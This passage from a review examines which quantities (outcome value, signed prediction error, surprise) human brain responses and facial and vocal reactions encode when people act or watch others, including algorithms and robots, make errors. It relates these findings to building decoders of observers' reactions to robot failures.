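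The results so far look like the signal predicted by Holroyd and Coles's theory, followed by two surprise signals, but Hoy and colleagues found a different pattern when they analysed bad and good outcomes separately. After bad outcomes, a larger error made the voltage at the front more negative, and the activity was strongest in the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second). After good outcomes, a larger error made the voltage more positive, mainly further back and in the slower delta band (1 to 4 cycles per second). Each response on its own was unsigned, meaning that it tracked the size of the error but not its direction.

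The combined data could not reveal the two responses because together they look the same as a single signed response. If one contributes −k|δ| after a bad outcome and the other contributes +k|δ| after a good one, their sum is kδ in both cases. Hoy and colleagues therefore call the signed effect an artefact of overlap. Which of the two responses appears still indicates the sign, but a decoder that uses only a frontal electrode, or only one frequency band, may miss much of one of them.

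The theta response may not be specific to bad news. Hoy and colleagues interpret it as a sign that behaviour needs adjusting. In their timing game, that usually meant after a loss. In a task whose rules can change, an unexpected win may also call for a new strategy, and other laboratories have recorded the response after such wins. This interpretation would also explain some of the evidence that the response encodes surprise.

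### A negativity for losses or a positivity for rewards

Subtracting the response to wins from the response to losses gives the same curve whether losses push the voltage down or wins push it up. Many researchers now favour the second reading, in which any relevant event produces a negative deflection at about 250 ms, called the N200, and a reward adds a positive wave, the reward positivity, that cancels much of it. *Action or Stimulus* (2026) cites a statistical decomposition in which Foti and colleagues found a negative component that was identical for rewards and non-rewards, and a positive one for rewards alone. *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility* (2025) reports a reward positivity about 200 ms after a reward in people and a similar one about 100 ms after a reward in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats.

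Weber and Bellebaum (2024), in *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback*, tested whether the size of a prediction error affects the brain response equally after wins and losses. Twenty people chose between symbols that won between 0 and 80 per cent of the time, and learned the result either one second or seven seconds later. In the FRN window, the estimated effect of the error's size was 1.71 for wins and 0.17 for losses, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The same difference appeared at both delays. This conflicts with Hoy and colleagues, who did find an effect of size after losses. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict, because in the learning model that Weber and Bellebaum fitted, participants learned from their wins and almost nothing from their losses.

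Holroyd and Coles's account also implies that the reward positivity should move from the result to the cue as people learn, as the dopamine response did in the monkeys. Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, looked for this shift in 73 adults who learned over 240 trials which of two symbols won more often. In the first half, the voltage was 3.45 µV after positive feedback and 1.92 µV after negative feedback. In the second half, the voltages were 1.73 and 1.10 µV, and the difference was no longer reliable. Meanwhile, the voltage after the cue rose from −2.7 to −1.5 µV.

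The pattern fits a positive prediction error better than it fits reward, since a win was worth the same in both halves. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because other parts of the response to feedback also shrank between the halves, so repetition may explain some of the drop. People who learned quickly showed no reliable difference between good and bad feedback in either half. Gao and colleagues suggest that in this group the shift had already happened early in training, but averages over half a session are too coarse to confirm this.

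Not every study finds an effect of expectation. *It's not what you expect* (Highsmith, Wuensch and colleagues, 2016) used a pattern-learning task without gambling and found that the negativity in 18 undergraduates was the same whether they had high or low expectations of winning. The sample was small, and the pooled data of Sambrook and Goslin are stronger evidence, but a single experiment can evidently miss the effect.

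### What each time window supports

Provided a person has acted, the best-supported measure of a signed prediction error for their own outcomes is the difference between the brain's responses to bad and good results, about 240 to 340 ms after the result. The evidence on each response alone is more specific.

| Response | Time and place | Best-supported quantity | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERN | About 80 ms after a wrong press, front and centre | Drop in expected value caused by the action, or advantage | Did not vanish where the theory predicts none |
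| Frontal theta negativity | About 200–300 ms after feedback, front | Size of a negative prediction error, or need to change behaviour | Weber and Bellebaum found no effect of size for losses |
| Reward positivity | About 240–340 ms, front to centre | Size of a positive prediction error | Overlaps the N200 and the P300 |
| P300 | From about 300 ms, back | Unsigned size of the prediction error | Hoy and colleagues trace part of it to wins alone |
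| Late frontal positivity | About 340–400 ms, front | Surprise | Hoy and colleagues know of no earlier report |

The label "FRN" can mislead because an electrode records the sum of all these responses. For example, at 280 ms a loss might contribute −2 µV and a win +2 µV, while a rare event adds 3 µV and a common one adds 1 µV. If wins and losses are equally common, losses are 4 µV more negative than wins. If losses are rare and wins common, the totals are +1 and +3 µV, and the gap shrinks to 2 µV. If rare events add 5 µV instead of 3, the gap disappears, even though the response to good and bad outcomes has not changed. Real recordings have the same problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, negative feedback was rarer than positive feedback and drew a P300 about 3 µV larger.

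The choice of measure can therefore change what the FRN appears to encode. When Hoy and colleagues applied two conventional FRN measures to their data, one also varied with the probability of the outcome and the other with the size of the error, but neither extra effect appeared in both halves of their sample. Interpreting a reported "FRN effect" requires knowing the time window, the electrode, how often good and bad outcomes occurred, and whether the person had a choice.

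A decoder usually receives a longer stretch of signal, such as the 0.8 seconds that Akinola and colleagues used, which covers every feedback response in the table. The features it learns depend on the differences between the events in its training data. If errors are rare, it can score well by detecting rarity, even if nothing it has learned responds to whether the outcome was good or bad.

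## What brain responses to watched actions and outcomes encode

Results from people who acted may not hold for observers, who press no button and often have no money at stake. Sambrook and Goslin excluded observers from the pooled data that best support a signed prediction error, so evidence about observers has to come from experiments in which people only watched.

Some of these experiments show the observer an outcome, such as the result of another person's bet. Others show an action, such as a button press that the observer immediately sees is wrong. For the sorting arm, the action is the gripper closing on the can's rim, and the outcome is the can landing in the bin or on the floor. A reward prediction error can arise when the observer sees either the action or the outcome, but an action prediction error can arise only when she sees the agent choose.

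### Whose loss it is

In *When decisions of others matter to me* (2010), Marco-Pallarés, Krämer and colleagues recorded EEG from a gambler and an observer seated next to each other. On each trial the gambler bet 5 or 25 cents and won or lost that amount. Sixteen observers had nothing at stake, sixteen won and lost the same amounts as the gambler, and sixteen lost when the gambler won and won when the gambler lost. The observers only had to count how often a particular result came up.

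| Person | More negative voltage after the gambler's | Time of the difference | Effect of a larger bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | losses | peak at 280 ms | larger difference |
| Observer with no stake | losses | 330–370 ms | none |
| Observer with the same stake | losses | 260–300 ms | difference reliable only for 25 cents |
| Observer with the opposite stake | wins | peak at 270 ms | larger difference, though only marginally reliable |

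Surprise cannot explain the reversal in the last row, because all the observers watched the same kind of bet and a win was about as likely for one group as for another. The direction of the response depended on who profited. The response followed the value of the result to the observer, but it might equally have followed the observer's reward prediction error, because Marco-Pallarés and colleagues varied the stakes but not the odds. If the expected value E stays the same throughout, the reward r and the prediction error r − E differ only by a constant.

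The response of observers with no stake is harder to explain, because they gained nothing from the gambler's wins and never had to play, so they had no reason to learn from the results. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues suggest that two processes contribute to an observer's response, one evaluating the consequences for herself and the other the consequences for the other person, and that the second dominates when she has nothing to gain or lose. Empathy might explain the second process, but they also cite an experiment by Leng and Zhou in which observers responded as strongly to a stranger's loss as to a close friend's. The no-stake observers' response came later than in the other groups and did not grow with the size of the bet, so a decoder could at best use it to roughly distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

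Personal relationships may still matter in some settings. Fukushima and Hiraki recorded pairs of acquaintances who competed for money. Women's responses were more negative when their partner lost, although they had won, while men's were more negative when their partner won. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues did not find this pattern, and neither did Itagaki and Katayama, whose participants watched a virtual player.

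Cui and colleagues' spectators were like the observers with the same stake, so a decoder calibrated on them would probably produce the wrong sign for a spectator who wanted the robot to fail.

### Prediction errors when someone else is learning

Testing for a prediction error requires outcomes of equal value that the observer expects on some trials but not on others. Learning tasks provide them, because a win surprises the observer less once they know which option usually wins.

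In *The feedback‐related negativity indexes prediction error in active but not observational learning*, Burnside, Fischer and Ullsperger (2019) had 20 people play in pairs. The players had to learn which of three options paid best, and swapped the roles of actor and observer every one to three trials. A learning model fitted to each person's choices estimated the prediction error on every trial. When people acted, the voltage at the front and centre of the head rose with the signed error between 200 and 350 ms after the result. When they watched, the error had no effect in that window.

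Worse outcomes went with a larger P300 in observers from about 300 ms, at both the front and the back of the head. The effect at the back was stronger in people who had acted. A decoder trained on observers could therefore learn to use this later response to tell good outcomes from bad ones, without any information about how the outcome compared with what the observer had expected.

A null result from 20 people is weak evidence, but *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (Vahedi, Bahic and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with 83. Participants learned which character in each of three pairs won more often. The two characters won 80 and 20 per cent of the time in the easiest pair, and 60 and 40 per cent in the hardest. In one session participants made the choices themselves, and in another, about a week apart, they watched the recorded choices of an earlier participant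 who was supposedly collecting points for both of them. Test blocks without feedback then measured what they had learned.

When participants chose, larger prediction errors made the voltage more positive after wins and more negative after losses, as expected of a signed prediction error. When they watched, the size of the error had no detectable effect. They did as well on the tests after watching as after choosing, so they had clearly learned from the results they watched. Vahedi and colleagues fitted the learning models to the test choices in both conditions, so a difference in fitting method does not explain the missing effect.

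Most of the 83 participants had a diagnosis of obsessive–compulsive or social anxiety disorder, but the diagnoses are unlikely to explain the result, because it agrees with the result from Burnside's sample. The weak incentive is a better reason for caution. Everyone received a flat 50 euros, so the watched player's points did not affect the observer's pay, and among the healthy participants and those with obsessive–compulsive disorder, the response did not reliably distinguish wins from losses. Observers with money at stake, like some in Marco-Pallarés's study, might show a prediction error that these observers did not.

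Averaged over wins and losses, the voltage in the FRN window was 3.8 µV more negative when people watched than when they chose, more than twice the average gap between losses and wins. A decoder calibrated on people controlling a device and then applied to spectators would have to correct for a shift of this kind, or it might classify outcomes as bad just because people were watching.

A prediction error should also fade as people learn. *From Feedback- to Response-based Performance Monitoring in Active and Observational Learning* (Bellebaum and Colosio, 2014) compared 15 people who learned by pressing buttons with 15 who learned from recordings of others doing so. As the active group learned, their brain response to negative feedback shrank and their response to their own wrong presses grew, as Holroyd and Coles's theory predicts. Neither response changed in the observers, although they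 learned just as well. If this also holds for people watching robots, the tenth can a robot drops will produce much the same response in the FRN window as the first, as expected if that response encodes only the value of the outcome.

Some evidence suggests that observers' expectations matter. Bellebaum and Colosio report an earlier experiment by Kobza and colleagues (2011) in which observers' responses to good and bad results differed only when the outcome was very unlikely. A larger effect appeared when observers had their own past performance to compare with. In *History of one's own performance modulates evaluative processing of another's action outcomes* (Ishii and Katayama, 2022), pairs of people took turns in random order at pressing a button one second after a signal, and each success by either player earned both of them 8 yen. One partner played at medium difficulty and succeeded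 about half the time. The other played either an easy version, with 74 per cent success, or a hard one, with 26 per cent.

The partner's errors drew a more negative response from observers who were failing most of their own attempts than from observers who were mostly succeeding, although the partner's success rate was the same. Ishii and Katayama suggest that observers judged the partner against their own record. To someone who fails three times in four, a partner who succeeds half the time looks skilled, so his errors are unexpected. The result would have been the opposite if the response had depended on how rare errors were, or if observers had expected the partner to do as they did. Errors were more common overall in the sessions where they drew the larger response. Ishii and Katayama proposed their explanation after seeing the result, and the study had 23 participants, but the explanation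 suggests that a spectator who struggles to pick up cans herself might respond more strongly to the arm's drops than one who finds the job easy.

### What imaging finds that EEG does not

If observers learn from other people's results, their brains must track how those results differ from expectation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can locate this activity better than EEG because it reaches deep structures that contribute little to the voltage at the scalp. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds.

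Burke and colleagues compared trials in which participants saw another player's choices and results with trials in which they saw only the choices, and with trials in which they learned on their own. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* summarises their finding that the outcome prediction error appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobes, and the action prediction error in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on their upper outer side. The same paper goes beyond correlation by testing people with damage to the ventromedial region, who learned less well from watching.

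Burke and colleagues found prediction errors with a reversed sign in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that usually responds to reward. According to Bellebaum and Colosio, observed outcomes activated this region most when they were worse than predicted, whereas a person's own outcomes do so when they are better. *Human Dorsal Striatum Encodes Prediction Errors during Observational Learning of Instrumental Actions* reports prediction errors in the neighbouring dorsal striatum of people who watched live video of another person working for sips of juice. *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults* reports them in the upper inner and the outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, more strongly in adults than in children.

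These results are compatible with the EEG studies, because an observer's brain can compute a prediction error in places that have little effect on the FRN. But an electrode cap gives no usable recording of the striatum, so a decoder that relies on one can't use prediction errors computed there. The light-based method described in the first section reaches only the outer layers of the brain. If Burke's map is right, a sensor over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is more likely to pick up surprise at the robot's action than disappointment at the outcome.

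Imaging studies can also find a response to failure without separating it from a response to the unexpected. *Vicarious Neural Processing of Outcomes during Observational Learning* identifies areas that respond specifically to other people's incorrect outcomes, including the posterior medial frontal cortex, close to the presumed source of the ERN. An incorrect outcome is unlikely as well as bad if the observer expects competence.

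### Watched errors before the result is known

An observer who knows the right answer can recognise a wrong response before seeing its outcome. Van Schie, Mars and colleagues (2004), in *Modulation of activity in medial frontal and motor cortices during error observation*, recorded people's brain activity while they did a fast reaction task and while they watched someone else do it. When the other person made an error, the observer's brain produced a negative voltage similar to the error-related negativity (ERN) that follows one's own errors. This observational ERN is smaller and comes later, between about 130 and 300 ms after the response, depending on the task.

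Van Schie and colleagues found that activity in the observers' motor cortex also differed between right and wrong moves. They measured it through the lateralized readiness potential, a voltage difference between the two sides of the head that builds up when a person prepares to move one hand. A spectator who keeps her hands still may therefore prepare the response she would give. That would support an action prediction error based on imagining one's own choice, as in Burke's formula.

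But the brain response to a wrong press has several possible explanations. When van Schie's participants did the task themselves, only 8.5 per cent of trials were clean errors, so people who know the task will expect correct responses. A wrong press is therefore unlikely, as well as bad for the other player and different from what the observer would have done. Separating these explanations requires a situation in which the observer expects a mistake.

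### The shell game

Kobza and Bellebaum (2013) created that situation with a version of the shell game. A ball lies under one of two shells, the shells change places several times, and a player has to point to the one that hides the ball. The observer watches from above and can see the ball throughout. In some games the ball moves to the other shell without the player seeing it, so the observer expects him to pick the empty shell. Psychologists call this a false-belief condition.

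| Hidden swap | Player points to | Actual result | From the player's point of view | For the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | shell with the ball | right | right | expected |
| No | empty shell | wrong | wrong | unexpected |
| Yes | shell with the ball | right | wrong | unexpected |
| Yes | empty shell | wrong | right | expected |

The negative response at the front of the head was larger for correct moves than for wrong ones when the player had been deceived. A signal of success and failure would have been larger for wrong moves. The pattern fits an action prediction error, which is large whenever the player does something unexpected.

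The last two columns of the table always vary together, which allows a rival reading, the vicarious-error account. A player who believes the ball is on the left but points to the right has made a mistake given his own belief, even if he happens to find the ball. An observer who takes his point of view might register that mistake as if it were her own. A later study from the same laboratory seemed to support this account, since people with higher scores on an empathy questionnaire showed larger responses to these moves.

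Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, tried to separate the two accounts by making some games harder. Each change of place took 850 ms in slow games and 255 ms in fast ones. They told observers that the player would often have to guess in the fast games, which should make the player's choice less predictable while leaving the table's fourth column the same. The difference in response between expected and unexpected moves should therefore shrink in fast games if the response reflects expectation, and stay the same if it reflects vicarious error.

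The player, supposedly a man called Daniel, was simulated by a program. It made him choose correctly in half of the games of each type, so correct and wrong moves were equally common overall. The analysis included 33 of the 38 people recruited, each with 420 games for the EEG. In another 48 trials, the game stopped before Daniel pointed to a shell, and observers had to say which one he would choose.

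These predictions show that the manipulation only partly worked. In slow games, observers expected a correct choice about 35 percentage points more often without a swap than with one. In fast games, the gap was about 15 points, mainly because speed lowered the expectation of a correct choice by about 27 points in games without a swap. In games with a swap, speed made no reliable difference to what observers expected, so half of the design could not test the two accounts as intended.

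Albrecht and Bellebaum first examined the component they had predicted from their earlier work, a negative peak between 250 and 420 ms after Daniel's choice. In fast games it was about 0.8 µV larger for wrong moves than for correct ones, whether or not there had been a swap. In slow games it did not differ reliably between conditions. The only effect in the predicted window thus fits a response to accuracy, or to the value of the result if the observer wanted Daniel to do well, rather than to expectation.

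After inspecting the waveforms, they also analysed an earlier negative peak, at about 159 ms. In slow games, this peak was larger for unexpected moves among observers with high empathy scores, who had also formed the sharpest expectations. Across all conditions, the peak was larger the less an observer expected a choice, based on her own predictions. The effect was significant (p = 0.034) but small, with expectation accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the other factors in the model (partial eta squared = 0.02). The estimated difference between a choice that was never expected and one that was always expected was 0.65 µV, so the 35-point gap in slow games corresponds to only about 0.2 µV. Adding the empathy score to the model did not explain any more of the variation.

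The early peak is the main support for the paper's conclusion that observers' responses reflect expectation and not vicarious error, but there are reasons for caution. Albrecht and Bellebaum had predicted a different time window, and they estimated each observer's expectation in each condition from 12 answers. More seriously, the pattern reversed in fast games. When there was no swap in these games, the peak was larger for correct moves, which observers had said they expected. Albrecht and Bellebaum suggest that observers implicitly compared fast games with slow ones and so underrated Daniel's chances in the fast games, but they did not measure this implicit expectation.

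A simpler explanation for the early timing may be that observers could form their expectation before the game started. Games with and without a swap came in separate blocks, and observers knew in advance which kind was coming. In the earlier studies, observers had to work out what to expect from each game.

In the difficulty test, a smaller difference in fast games would also not have ruled out either account, because speed could weaken a vicarious error as well as an expectation. A player who loses track of the ball has no firm belief that his choice could contradict.

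Evidence from other methods favours expectation, with exceptions. Albrecht and Bellebaum report that Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz (2014) found increased medial prefrontal activity after unexpected moves, whether correct or wrong. But Pezzetta and colleagues (2018) showed observers everyday actions in virtual reality and found a larger response to errors even when errors outnumbered correct actions. Observers may have kept expecting such simple actions to succeed despite the errors they saw, in which case error frequency was a poor measure of their expectation. Or the response may depend on whether the action fails. *Slip or fallacy* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2023), a study of pianists, argues that unsigned surprise fits observed actions better than Holroyd and Coles's signed account.

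The shell-game results count most clearly against treating every such response as punishment, since a correct but unexpected move can draw one too.

### Errors by algorithms

An observer can form an expectation of a machine in the same way, by seeing how often it is right. In *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018), people watched four algorithms judge which way an arrow pointed. Two algorithms were right 90 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. A cover story attributed one of each pair to the world's best programmers and the other to poor ones. The arrow was easy to see, so the 19 people in the analysis always knew the correct answer.

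Between 202 and 242 ms after the algorithm's choice, observers' voltage was more negative after errors than after correct choices (−0.01 µV against 2.03 µV), and the algorithm's reliability made no difference. Between 286 and 346 ms, the voltage was more positive after errors, and reliability had a large effect. The table shows the average voltage in this later window beside the quantities from the second section, which are calculated on the assumption that observers had learned each algorithm's true success rate, with a correct choice worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

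| Watched choice | Surprise (bits) | Signed prediction error | Late voltage (µV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90 per cent reliable | 0.15 | +0.1 | 0.20 |
| Correct, 60 per cent reliable | 0.74 | +0.4 | 1.23 |
| Wrong, 60 per cent reliable | 1.32 | −0.6 | 3.61 |
| Wrong, 90 per cent reliable | 3.32 | −0.9 | 6.29 |

The assumption is reasonable, since participants' trust ratings matched the algorithms' actual reliability after the first block with each one. The late voltage rises with surprise from row to row. Accuracy alone cannot explain the difference between the last two rows. A signed prediction error does not fit the first two rows well, because if a worse-than-expected choice makes the voltage more positive, the better-than-expected choice in the second row should have produced the lowest voltage. This evidence against a signed prediction error is weak, though, because the two rows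 differ by only 1 µV and each average has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 µV.

The action prediction error, 1 − p, runs from 0.1 to 0.9 down the table and fits just as well, because observers in this task learn the algorithm's choice and whether it was correct at the same time. The experiment also can't show whether an error affects the response beyond being improbable, because errors were less common than correct choices for all four algorithms. Including an algorithm that was right 40 per cent of the time would have helped, because its correct choices would have been as improbable as the errors of the algorithms that were right 60 per cent of the time.

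The late response resembles the P300, which also grows as events become rarer. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, note that some researchers regard the error positivity as a P300 to errors. De Visser and colleagues interpret the late response as a sign of how much observers trust the machine, and it did grow with their trust ratings. If it is a surprise response, both descriptions hold, because people are more surprised by errors from a machine they trust. But it would then be a poor reward signal, because the same error would produce a larger response when a good algorithm made it.

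The cover story affected the first trust ratings but had no detectable effect on the brain responses. People replaced what they had been told with what they saw, which was easy in a task with obvious answers. In harder tasks, a machine's reputation might influence people for longer.

Comparing this experiment with the 2020 shell game shows that the timing of a brain response is weak evidence of what it encodes. Albrecht and Bellebaum found that the early response depended on expectation and the late one on accuracy. De Visser and colleagues found the reverse. The studies measured the late response differently, one as a negative peak and the other as a positive average. De Visser and colleagues also suspect that the early response was too small and noisy for them to detect an effect of reliability.

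### Errors by robots

Studies with robots are more complicated because the errors take time to unfold and failures look different from successes. Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, showed people videos of a robot arm pouring orange juice into a cup or spilling it on the table. In a second experiment, a humanoid robot and a non-humanoid one tried to pick up a ball. Failures were about as common as successes.

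For the juice, decoders using slow brain waves (below 20 Hz) distinguished failures from successes with an average accuracy of 62 per cent in five people. For the ball, accuracy was 53 per cent in eleven people, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Chavarriaga and colleagues suggest 80 per cent as a benchmark for useful error decoding.

If failures and successes are equally common, a decoder can't succeed by detecting rarity alone, but the juice result could still reflect things other than outcome value. The liquid became visible 400 to 600 ms earlier in the videos of spills, and a puddle on a table looks different from juice in a cup, so the decoder may have picked up the brain's response to these visual differences. Observers also had to report after each video whether the action had been correct, which gave them a reason to sort events into right and wrong. Welke and colleagues suggest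 that the result was better with juice because a spill may provoke a stronger emotional reaction than a failed grasp. The response would then depend on value, but the experiment did not measure how much people minded either failure.

Evidence is mixed on whether observers respond to a machine as they do to a person. De Visser and colleagues cite an imaging study in which human and machine errors activated the medial prefrontal cortex very similarly, and other work in which the response depended on how human the machine looked. Outcomes may differ from actions in this respect. Fukushima and Hiraki (2009) found that observers' empathy affected their response to another person's gains and losses, but not to those of a computer program. If so, a spectator with nothing at stake might respond less, or less consistently, to a robot's losses than Marco-Pallarés's observers did to a gambler's. The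 late surprise response in de Visser's study, however, occurred without a human agent.

Even the direction of the late response can change with the setting. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, people supervised an automated system in a changing, more complex display and distinguished its errors from its correct responses 97.6 per cent of the time. Between about 530 and 610 ms after the system's response, the voltage was more positive for correct responses than for errors. A decoder trained on de Visser's arrows to read a late positive voltage as an error would have misclassified the system's correct responses as errors on that part of the signal.

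## What faces, voices and gestures show when people watch machines

Cameras and microphones can record reactions in places where nobody would wear an electrode cap, such as a hallway or a hospital. As with brain responses, the question is whether the same event draws a different reaction once the observer's expectations have changed. A clean delivery after a run of drops tests this as well as another drop does. Few researchers who study faces and voices have deliberately varied expectations, but several have filmed people through a series of errors, which must have changed what those people expected.

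Most of the people filmed were also using the machine. They had ordered a coffee or given an instruction, so they had a stake in the result and sometimes a reason to signal that the machine had failed. Someone who only watches may show less of a reaction.

### A coffee robot in a university hallway

For about three weeks, Stiber and colleagues left a coffee-making robot arm in a hallway with no experimenter present. People ordered on a touch screen and then watched the arm load a capsule, place a cup and press the button. The researchers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the capsule, and then correct them. It also made unplanned mistakes that it could not repair. The 49 participants took part in 39 interactions, alone or in groups, and saw 43 errors.

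People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, or 97.67 per cent. But they also reacted a great deal when nothing was wrong.

| Behaviour | After an error (% of 43 errors) | At other times (% of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Freezing | 14 | 0 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44 | 0 |

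The columns are not strictly comparable. An interaction lasted 5.4 minutes on average and the first reaction to an error 9.5 seconds, so a smile had far more time to occur in the second column. Even so, a smile alone is weak evidence of whether the robot has just failed, and smiles were just as ambiguous in Cui and colleagues' recordings of people watching Robotaxi, a driving game. A grimace is much more specific to errors, but it followed only one error in five. The coders also knew which periods contained errors, because they analysed those periods separately.

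Some participants treated correct actions as errors. By design, the robot arm gripped cups tightly, took two at a time so that hot drinks would be easier to hold, and tugged hard at the capsule dispenser. These actions did not spoil the coffee, so the reactions to them fit an action prediction error better than a judgement of the outcome.

The most informative result comes from the seven people who used the robot more than once. Three of them had seen an error on an earlier visit and reacted when it did not recur. One said "oh it worked this time". Another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. People also reacted within a single visit when the robot got the first coffee wrong and the second right, and they did so at the step where the error had occurred.

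Picking up a capsule correctly is worth the same to a customer on every visit, so outcome value alone doesn't explain these reactions. Like Observer B in the second section, the customers had come to expect a failure. Surprise and signed prediction error would each produce a reaction here. The smile and the thumbs up favour signed prediction error, though a smile is weak evidence and only one person gave a thumbs up.

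Three people are very few, and Stiber and colleagues did not compare each person's reaction with their own reaction to the same step before any error. The finding still matters for building decoders, because a program that learns to treat a burst of visible activity as a sign of error may record the robot's recovery as another failure.

Returning customers also lost interest. Five of the seven stopped filming the robot, and three walked away, looked at their phones or read the consent forms. A missing reaction can therefore mean that the event was expected or that nobody was watching.

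### Reactions that weaken with repetition

If reactions encode surprise or prediction error, they should weaken when the same thing keeps happening. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two sets of recordings in which people's faces became less active over a session.

In the first, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders, each with a humanoid robot as a teammate. The robot kept to its own half of the screen in the first two games, crossed over three times to help in the third and fourth, and crossed once in the last two, after clearing its own side. Candon and colleagues added up the strength of all the facial action units during each visit. The total was higher on the first visit of the third game, when the robot had never helped before, than on the last visit of the fourth, and it was lower still in the last two games.

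The drop between the third and fourth games is consistent with fading surprise, because the robot was doing much the same thing in both. The further drop is harder to interpret. A single visit near the end of a game differs from three visits during it, and a player who had got used to more help may have been disappointed. The session also lasted about 35 minutes, so people may have been tired.

In the second set, 40 people sat for six photographs taken by a small robot that told jokes, asked them to smile or moved its head before each shot. Their facial activity fell slightly over the session, but its correlations with time were low. It rose over the four actions before each photograph, probably more because people were getting ready for the camera than because they were judging the robot. Facial activity therefore has several causes.

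Adding up action units also loses the difference between positive and negative reactions, because a broad smile and a deep frown can produce the same total. These recordings can therefore show that reactions shrank, but not whether approval or disapproval did.

Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to errors in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*. The 42 participants told a "trainee robot", played by a human actor in mirrored sunglasses, which of four baskets each of twelve items should go into. For 26 of them, the actor deliberately got items 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12 wrong. People usually reacted more strongly to the first error than to the last. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor after the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" after the fourth.

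Errors can quickly become expected on this schedule. Suppose a participant keeps count of the actor's successes and failures, starting as if she had already seen one of each. At item 5, after four successes, she gives an error a probability of 1/6, a surprise of 2.58 bits. The probability rises to 4/11 at item 10 and 6/13 at item 12, so the surprise falls to 1.46 and then 1.12 bits. If a correct basket is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, her prediction error over the same items shrinks from −0.83 to −0.64 and then −0.54. The outcome value of each error is still 0, so a reaction that tracked only outcome value would not decline.

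Barnard and colleagues judged the strength of reactions from video and did not measure facial action units. They also saw people who showed no reaction to an error. Some of them repeated the instruction more loudly or in more detail, so they had noticed the mistake even though their faces did not show it. Others apologised, apparently thinking they had given a poor instruction. A decoder can learn little about how well the robot chose its action from the nervous laugh of someone who blames herself.

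### Reactions that grow with repetition

*Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 59 children aged 8 to 10 asked a small robot to fetch the researcher. The robot replied three times that it did not understand, and complied only on the fourth request. Confusion was common after the first two failures, and frustration dominated after the third. With each failure, the children took longer to respond, and more of them ignored the robot or looked round for an adult.

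The researchers had copied the procedure from an earlier experiment with 26 adults, who also moved from confusion to frustration. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) used the videos of those adults to train a separate detector for each person. Detectors that used facial features and were trained on reactions to all three failures distinguished the time before any error from the time after one with 93.5 per cent accuracy. When they were trained only on reactions to the first failure, their accuracy on the second and third was 74 per cent.

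The drop suggests that a later failure looks different on the face from a first one, but some of the 19-point gap may exist because the first test was easier. For that test, Liu and colleagues shuffled the video frames before dividing them into training and test sets, so many test frames came from the same moments as training frames. There was no such overlap when the detector learned only from first failures and was tested on later ones.

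The third study, *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), used a hospital crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies, that told people which drawer to open. Most of the 41 participants completed five trials in random order, four with a different failure each and one without. They later named their main emotion in each trial. Confusion accounted for 45 per cent of answers on the first trial, but its odds fell by about a quarter with each trial, while the odds of frustration rose by about a third.

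If people grow more frustrated as a machine keeps failing, something must be growing besides surprise, a fixed outcome value or the prediction error for a single event. Surprise and the prediction error both shrink as people come to expect failure, and a fixed outcome value predicts the same reaction to every failure.

Each failure may be worse for the person than the last. After three failed requests, a person has lost more time and has less reason to expect the next attempt to work, whereas participants in the laundry study could correct each mistake and move on to the next item. Adults and children also rephrased their requests and changed their tone, and a demanding voice may be an attempt to get through to the robot, which a spectator with nothing to ask for would have no reason to make.

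The coffee robot produced both patterns, with repeated failures increasing some people's visible reactions and ending others'. When it failed to correct an error, its next steps often made matters worse. After dropping a capsule, for example, it mimed loading one, closed the machine and brewed plain water. People reacted again to 14 of 22 such errors, and in nine cases their reactions became more explicit, as when "Oh no" gave way to an explanation of why no coffee would come. Over several separate errors, some people jeered or stepped in to help, while others looked at their phones.

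Some of Batra and colleagues' participants reacted to success much like the coffee customers who were pleased that the robot worked. After successful trials, 31 per cent named surprise as their main emotion and 25 per cent named relief. After failures, only 8 of 153 answers were surprise. Four trials failed for every one that succeeded, so people had apparently come to expect failure. *When Success Is Surprising*, a study of how children use other people's surprise to judge competence, notes that a surprised reaction strictly reveals only what the watcher believed beforehand, which may differ from how competent the watched person is.

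One result in the crash-cart data does resemble a fixed outcome value. Participants rated failures as far more unpleasant than successes, and the ratings showed no visible trend from the first trial to the last, although the emotions participants named did change. But they gave all their ratings after the session, when they already knew how every trial had ended, and each failure was of a new type. Both facts left expectations little chance to affect the ratings.

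### Feelings and prediction errors

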